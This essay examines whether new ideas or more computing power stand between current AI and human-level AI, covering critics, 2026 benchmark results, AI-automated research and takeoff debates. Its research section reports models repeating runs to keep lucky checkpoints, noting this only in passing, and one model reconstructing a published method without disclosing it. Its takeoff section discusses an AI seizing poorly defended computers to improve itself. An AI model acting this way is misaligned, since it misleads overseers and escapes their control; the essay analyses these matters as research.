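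The period from about 1970 to 1990 is the closest thing to a test because, if Moravec was right, the computing power available to an AI program hardly changed. Researchers had important ideas in those years, including backpropagation and Fukushima's convolutional network, and the LSTM followed in 1997. But nobody could try these ideas on a million photographs or a billion words with the computers they had, and most of the field worked on other things.

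## Who still says that new ideas are needed, and on what evidence?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers." He said that researchers looked for ideas from 2012 to 2020, and that companies mostly scaled up existing ones from 2020 to 2025. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

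McCarthy thought that ideas were missing and that old computers were good enough. Most people who say today that ideas are missing accept that a human-level program will need enormous computers, at least to learn, but argue that these won't be sufficient. One exception is the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a brainlike method that needs little computing power.

Sutskever partly shared McCarthy's view of research. He said researchers can test an idea without the largest computer in the world, pointing out that AlexNet used two graphics cards and that the experiments in the original transformer paper used no more than 64. But Gundlach and colleagues found that a small experiment can understate an idea's value.

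### A survey of 475 researchers

The most quoted evidence that researchers agree with Sutskever is a survey by the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published with a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). The society asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to McCarthy's human-level AI. Seventy-six percent of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely." The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 percent of the 475 participants worked at universities and 53 percent were in North America. Van der Weij reports that only 19 percent worked at companies, although companies train nearly all the largest models.

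The question covered all current approaches, not only language models, so the result is broader than people often assume. But participants chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. Only 31 percent answered the ones on robots and other AI with a body, for example, and AAAI warned that this group had selected itself. The AGI question may have the same problem.

The question also didn't measure how much researchers thought was missing. A researcher who thought language models only needed a better memory could give the same answer as one who thought neural networks were a dead end. The panel listed several gaps, including long-term planning, learning continuously, remembering particular events, and reasoning about causes.

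Stuart Russell, who had defended the field against Minsky in 2003, was skeptical this time. TechSpot quotes him as saying that investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced without a comparable effort to understand what was going on. He also thought the benefits of conventional scaling had leveled off, which looks premature given what happened over the next eighteen months.

More recent surveys have mostly asked about dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. Those dates leave plenty of time for new discoveries, but the panel answered in April and May, before most of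 the year's results in mathematics.

### What do the critics think is missing?

Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a model of the physical world. He left Meta to build one at his own company, AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His favorite argument compares a language model with a four-year-old, and he repeated it in an interview that 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) covered on November 30. A large model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

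30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. From this, LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports the conclusion only weakly. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is the same as in the second before, so a byte of video carries much less new information than a byte of text. Children born blind also grow up as intelligent as anyone else. Meta's world model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it could do far less than a four-year-old. This suggests that AI needs a new method rather than more visual data, which is LeCun's underlying point.

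LeCun's evidence from robots and cars is better. He said in Seoul in October, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a new task without training. He said language models succeed at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. This explanation has become hard to accept, because a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for eighty years isn't predictable in any ordinary sense, even if a computer can check each step.

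Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson," thinks language models lack a way to learn from experience. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. He wants agents that keep learning this way for as long as they run. He suggested that language models, which many people had taken as the best example of his lesson, could be overtaken by systems that learn from experience, because language models depend on knowledge that people wrote down. His objection applies less to reasoning models, which learn from rewards, but they still begin with human text and normally stop learning when training ends.

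Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also considers such *continual learning* a gap. In late 2025 he said that AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, might need one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. In 2026, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he said he expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis therefore holds two beliefs that McCarthy thought incompatible: that something fundamental may still be missing, and that we can roughly predict when AI will reach human level.

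Sutskever said that models generalize much worse than people do. He described a model that fixes a bug, introduces a second one, and then brings back the first when the user complains. He compared models to a student who practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours and became one of the best at it, but had a less successful career than a classmate who practiced for 100. He said he had ideas about the cause but couldn't discuss them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is working on the problem, and he expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years.

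François Chollet made much the same complaint and built a test around it. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and in 2019 he published a set of colored-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver has to infer a new rule from a few examples. In 2024 he argued that the industry's focus on language models had set back AGI by five to ten years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) quoted the remark two years later. His company, Ndea, combines neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the examples.

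Of these critics, the psychologist Gary Marcus has views closest to McCarthy's and Minsky's. He has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules alongside them. In 2025 he claimed that models that write and run programs had vindicated him. Writing and running programs does help models a lot, but the models that solved five Olympiad problems that year worked in ordinary English, so those problems didn't require adding explicit symbols and rules.

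Marcus has at least set a date by which part of his view can be tested. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that no AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

### The case that present methods are enough

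The opposing argument is mostly an extrapolation. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd identified four drivers of progress: training on more text, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building agents around them. He predicted that all four would keep working until 2028. In October 2026 he reviewed his forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that all four had kept working so far and that his figures for the end of 2026 were too low. Superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

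Fortune (2025) reported that one of those leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026." As of December 2026, that date has proved too early, at least by McCarthy's standard of doing what people can do in the world.

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, concludes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate a major part of AI research. He uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and twelve hours by the spring of 2026.

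Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has the longest record as a forecaster. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines Minimal AGI as an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do, which is a lower standard than Hassabis's. Legg had already given 2028 as his average date for human-level AI on his blog in 2011, before AlexNet and the transformer existed. He reasoned that computing power and data would keep growing, and that this growth would lead people to develop methods that could use them. This reasoning is incompatible with McCarthy's claim about timing.

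The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "present methods" keep changing. Reasoning training, for example, was a new idea in 2024 but a present method by 2026. People who expect present methods to be enough usually expect hundreds more improvements, and the idea that others say is missing may be one of these. The two sides still disagree about whether the same general approach, in which a large network learns from text and then from rewards, will close the remaining gaps.

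### Tests that models now pass

AI systems have improved very quickly on several tests designed to expose those gaps. Chollet and colleagues published ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its puzzles are small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, at least as well as a professional.

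| Test | Earlier best score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The November figures for the Remote Labor Index come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and those for the puzzles from two newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz.

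People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent, but only with software that its testers had adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, so part of the perfect score came from people who built the right tools around the model. Even so, 70 percent is remarkable on a test that every model had failed eight months earlier.

These results count against the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen. The first grid puzzles lasted about five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent in December 2024 using a great deal of computing power. The second set lasted at most twenty months, and the third about eight. Chollet never claimed that passing one of his tests would prove a machine had general intelligence. He wrote in 2024 that we'll know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to invent tasks that are easy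 for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a reasonable standard, but each new test has lasted less time than the one before, and developers can prepare for a kind of puzzle once they know it exists.

AI's results in mathematics are even harder to explain as repetition, because nobody had the answers. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size on a plane, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's *Milestone* page records that a model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. By November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the mathematics blogger djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples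 made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so the models weren't succeeding just by searching for counterexamples.

According to 凤凰网, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a paper, much as LeCun does, that language models can't replace human genius because they can't make creative leaps. That claim is hard to defend for mathematics after 2026, but it may still be true of science, where someone has to decide what the problem is. Hassabis has proposed a test of this, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

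### Work that still fails

Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index also means that nearly three in five of its projects weren't good enough. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its own work to do. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's data on its own researchers. By November 2026, agents could finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

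Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data undermine the forecasts. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he finds that the best models of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. OpenAI's internal data give a figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's give about 9 minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because employees also give agents vague or impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. But an agent that finishes nearly half of three-hour tasks and reaches 80 percent reliability only on twelve-minute ones is limited more by its unreliability than by the difficulty of the tasks. Sutskever's returning bug is an example of the same weakness.

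Judgment is the other clear gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) expanded METR's tests to include tasks with no definite right answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

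This pattern fits the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and it's much harder to reward a good choice of research direction because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. A skeptic can say that solving this problem requires a new idea, but an optimist can reply that models once failed at checkable tasks too, and that their judgment is improving more slowly because it's harder to reward.

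### Could AI find the missing ideas?

McCarthy and his colleagues assumed that people would have to supply the ideas. The Dartmouth proposal has a heading called "Self-Improvement," but it attributes self-improvement to "a truly intelligent machine," which would already have the ideas AI was missing. A machine that is still below human level in many ways might also find some of the ideas it needs to reach human level.

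Machines have found good algorithms. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found the core of a new method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that it did this with no human input. Most theorists had believed that any method must take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and this one doesn't. The Dartmouth proposal had called for this kind of work on efficient methods.

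AI has also improved the software that trains AI, though mostly in small ways. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* examines a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human researchers cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the model's weights. Contestants credited AI systems with help on four recent improvements. In a separate project, an AI's version of a program used in predicting protein structures beat the best human versions by more than 15 percent. The experts who had set the task said the AI's strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better."

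Epoch AI tried to test invention directly, with something like a miniature Einstein Test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), addresses Minsky's old credit-assignment problem. The model uses feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, to work out which words it would now choose differently, rather than learning only whether its whole answer was right. It then trains itself to make the new choices without the feedback.

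Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics-card time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the luckiest. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent, and the useful part seems to have come from earlier methods that the model could see. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. It also repeated runs, "purely to fish for better checkpoints," and mentioned this only in passing in its write-up.

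The human paper was probably in the training data of newer models, so they no longer had to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, because the models also struggled to make it work.

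This evidence is useful, but it comes from a single problem. Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, and we don't know how many human researchers would have found anything as good with the same computing power and no hint. A fairer test would give several human teams the same assignment.

A more natural comparison comes from *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

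The companies are nevertheless making faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern," able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still decide which ideas to pursue.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR concluded that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But an agent can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who already have ideas. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the models' own ideas, because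 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

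## Would a late discovery bring a sudden jump on computers that already exist?

If the adequacy claim is true, nobody will have to build new computers when the missing idea arrives. McCarthy saw part of what this implies in 1974. He expected more speed and memory to make a human-level machine much smarter, so he thought it unrealistic to imagine robots as another race of humans. One of the first problems he wanted to give such a program was to work out the consequences of different policies for using it. But he admitted that all this was like "concocting a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits."

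By 2007 McCarthy also thought an AI system could raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, though he wrote that AI had not yet reached the level where this could begin. He didn't estimate how fast either process would go. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI *takeoff*, and they disagree about whether it would take days or decades.

### How many copies could start at once?

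The usual argument for a fast takeoff on existing computers goes like this:

1. A program with human-level ability can run on a fairly modest computer.
2. Nobody discovers how to write it for a long time. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and companies buy a great many of them for other purposes.
3. Copying a program costs almost nothing.
4. Soon after the first one works, its owner can therefore run as many copies as the available chips allow, or fewer copies at higher speed.

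The idle or divertible computing power in the fourth step is called the *hardware overhang*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts it with the case where someone writes the software before the hardware to run it is cheap. The first systems would then be few and expensive.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that the first AI will take a lot of research to design, but copying it will only take enough hardware. Muehlhauser and Bostrom added in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) that AIs could quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

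The number of copies is a simple division:

copies = total computing power ÷ computing power needed for one copy

Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 2 × 10²² in all. This is a round number for illustration, and probably a low one for the end of 2026. The result depends almost entirely on how much computing power one copy needs:

| Operations a second for one copy | Basis | Copies |
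|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | High end of most estimates based on neurons | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain | 20 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's estimate, or one gaming card | 200 million |
| 10¹³ | Low end of most estimates based on neurons | 2 billion |
| 10⁶ | A PDP-10 | 20 quadrillion |

The last row follows from McCarthy's claim about the 1970s if an ordinary laboratory machine was fast enough. The chips would run out of memory before reaching that many copies. At 80 gigabytes a chip and 1.2 megabytes a program, they could hold about 1.4 trillion copies, or about 170 for every person alive. The first row's figure gives about as many copies as a large company has employees, though the copies could work 168 hours a week.

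Copies don't add up to a bigger mind, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a very fast takeoff, has pointed out that four chimpanzees are no substitute for one human. The history of language models supports him. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so the computers that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could have generated about 900 billion in the same time. If training took three months, that is about 115,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 11,000 copies generating ten tokens a second each. OpenAI could have run thousands of copies of GPT-3 in 2020, but running many copies of a weak model doesn't add much to what a single copy can do.

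### One insight or thousands

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec in 1998, argued about takeoff on a blog they shared. Their posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would make such a plan believable. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs thousands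 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why AI progress might suddenly jump. One was a hardware overhang, meaning that computers already had speed that AI programs weren't using well. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. He suspected that the brain uses so many neurons at once mainly to make up for their slowness. A program that did the same thinking in a better order might therefore need less total computing power than the brain and still run much faster.

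Yudkowsky also imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. If it took over the poorly defended computers on the internet, it might have ten thousand times as much computing power. That might make it only ten times faster, but each later improvement to its code would apply to all those computers and help it find the next improvement sooner. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction sustains itself. He didn't think hardware could make up for a bad program, and wrote that he wouldn't fear CYC on a computer the size of the Moon.

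Yudkowsky also described a course of events that would count somewhat against his view. Programmers who only partly understood intelligence might build a mind that used huge amounts of hardware, and improve it fairly smoothly until it reached average human ability. This is close to what has happened so far. But he ruled out a mind that kept improving smoothly past very smart humans without ever understanding its own workings. Current models are far better than most people at mathematics but worse than a competent employee at many ordinary jobs, so it isn't yet clear whether he was right about that.

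Hanson's position has also had mixed results. Yudkowsky understood him to expect many specialized AIs that traded knowledge and skills, with none more capable overall than a person, though he warned that he might have misread Hanson. Yudkowsky replied that humanlike performance at a job such as biology research would require a mind that could learn many other jobs. General-purpose models have largely supported Yudkowsky on this point. But he also thought AI projects would seldom build on what other AI systems had learned, and developers now do this whenever they start from a pretrained model. A large community also accumulated thousands of small insights, as Hanson expected.

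### A worse version first

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a formula for how fast a system's intelligence improves. It divides the effort applied to improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, by the system's *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a slow one as taking decades or centuries.

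In this formula, a late discovery could make recalcitrance very low. According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thought this could happen if researchers found one last key insight when much else was ready. The system would then go from barely working to working well, with fast computers and large stores of data already available to it.

One member of the group objected that developers would already have given a subhuman AI all the hardware it could use, leaving no overhang when it reached human level. The objection is good if the subhuman AI is worth running on expensive computers. It fails if more hardware doesn't improve the AI until the last idea is in place, just as more training doesn't help a perceptron learn exclusive-or.

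In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential case for gradual change. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would already transform the economy and military power. The better version would then have to compete with widespread AI that was nearly as good.

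His idea of slow would seem fast to most people. He proposed a test, quoted by AI Impacts, predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At about 3 percent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. Neither kind of doubling has happened, so the test hasn't settled the dispute.

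Tom Davidson later tried to put numbers on the gradual view. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives these probabilities, on the condition that human-level AI arrives by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% |
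| Under 1 year | about 25% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% |

Davidson described the numbers as still very much in flux, but an assumption behind them matters more here. In the version that Open Philanthropy published, he assumed that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that better ideas only reduce that amount. This means he assumed that the missing-ideas claim was false for 2020. His model is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if McCarthy was right, because in the model more computing power can make up for the lack of any idea.

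### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes assumes the opposite, which puts him closer to McCarthy than almost anyone else now writing about takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he thinks is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a small genome, and without modification it produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savanna.

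He guesses that a program using this algorithm could match a person on something like one gaming graphics card. Unlike McCarthy, he expects the program to learn what it knows, so he needs the card to be enough for training as well as for running. He suggests that training might take a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, the model OpenAI trained in 2022:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² operations

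Ten data-center chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in 23 days, roughly close to his guess of a couple of weeks. The total computation is about a thirtieth of that in an 18-year childhood at Carlsmith's middle estimate, but it is within Carlsmith's range, which includes lower estimates of what the brain needs. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford such a computer. Enough chips would already exist to run hundreds of millions of copies (third row of the table of copies above).

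Byrnes's forecast is extreme because it allows only zero to two years, and no more than about 30 person-years of research, for a method to go from seeming irrelevant to being far better than people at nearly everything. (*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, allows millions of person-years for the same transition.) Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brainlike program would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and few people would notice it until it could do something that language models couldn't. By then, he thinks, the hard part would be over, and more artificial neurons, higher speed and copying would take the program past human level without it having to redesign itself.

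Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years. To explain how such a simple method could still be unknown, he points to wheeled suitcases and to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. But AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and this weakens another part of his argument. He had expected language models to remain research tools of the same general kind as a search engine. If they can find proofs like that, they might also help find his algorithm, and their users would know it was coming.

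### The replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, answered that Christiano's argument doesn't depend on language models. An early version of the new method would be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Someone with a huge cluster would run it and automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the method with language models. Greenblatt pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing such models took years.

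Byrnes replied that the early version wouldn't impress anyone, because parts of a brain that can't yet do anything new are easy to ignore. Another commenter objected that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the human brain can't be an all-or-nothing design. A third compared the brain to a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. This comparison applies only if researchers copy the brain, because if they invent their own method, they will probably build cruder working versions first.

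Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about what the history of Go shows. Byrnes wrote that it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and very little to get it far beyond. Greenblatt estimated that the second stage takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and noted that Go programs had spent years in the human range. When Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and his new method to AlphaGo, Greenblatt said this implied that language models would automate much human work first, which is very different from the brain-in-a-basement scenario.

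How hard it is to increase computing power 300-fold depends on how much the first working version uses. If it runs on ten chips, its owner can rent 3,000 the same week. If it already needs the largest cluster in the world, and training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the increase takes about four years. The disagreement about takeoff is therefore mostly about how big a computer the first impressive version will need.

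Byrnes returned to the argument in 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Greenblatt's view implies that a new method improves for years through a long series of discoveries. Using the work of Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes estimated that changes to the core learning method had improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer and the correction of one mistake about how to scale it. He concluded that researchers get near a method's limit soon after they find it, but he called the evidence weak and said he was no expert on language models.

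One of his own examples shows how much the conclusion depends on what he counts. Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding hardware gains, better methods and data produced a 100-fold improvement over seven years. Byrnes would also exclude the data, because he doesn't expect a brainlike program to depend on a prepared collection of text. That leaves a factor of 12.5. If the first brainlike program needed a thousand times too much computation, as Greenblatt supposes, progress at that rate would take about 19 years to remove the excess. Byrnes can reply that experiments on small computers would go much faster, but that is true only if he is right about which computers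 are needed.

### What has happened since 2012

So far, capabilities have mostly risen along with spending, and through publicly known systems. GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs in 2019, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in 2020, and each later generation was useful enough to pay for part of the next. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen quickly but without a sudden jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. About 13 months after GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

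Individual tests look very different, and some have gone from almost zero to nearly solved within a year. Part of the reason is arithmetic. In the model that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for mathematics, the chance of answering a typical question depends on the gap between the system's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

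A system whose ability is three units below a question's difficulty answers correctly about 5 percent of the time, and a system three units above answers correctly about 95 percent of the time. If every question on a test is about equally hard, steady progress through those six units looks like a sudden breakthrough.

Reasoning training is the best recent example of an idea that arrived when the hardware was already in place. Epoch AI found a one-time jump in ability when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. That held for three of its four measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. So a late idea produced a jump on existing computers, but the jump was limited and rivals soon reproduced it. Developers still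 had to scale up the training over the next two years.

This record is fairly strong evidence against a sudden jump from present methods. The leading companies already use their largest clusters to train and run these models, so they have little idle hardware that a modest improvement could put to use. Whatever model comes next, a slightly worse one is probably already on sale. AI that speeds up AI research could still cause a jump, but the improvement would build on systems that people are already watching.

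The record is weaker evidence about a method nobody has found, because trends in benchmark scores reflect only methods that work. In 2011, the trend in image recognition gave little warning of AlexNet, which came from a neglected field and was trained on two gaming graphics cards. AlexNet is a partial precedent for Byrnes's view, since it cut the error rate by less than half, and models that could do a range of office work took another decade of rising spending. Chess also had an overhang, since a 1994 desktop could have run champion-level software, but developers reached that level through years of small improvements.

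The jump Byrnes describes would happen only if the unknown method needed little computing power and stayed unimpressive until it was almost finished. The brain is some evidence for the first condition. The second rests mainly on an argument about imitation, and no past AI method has gone from obscurity to far beyond human level across many fields within two years. But if such a method is found, the data centers that companies are now building for language models will already provide the computing overhang.
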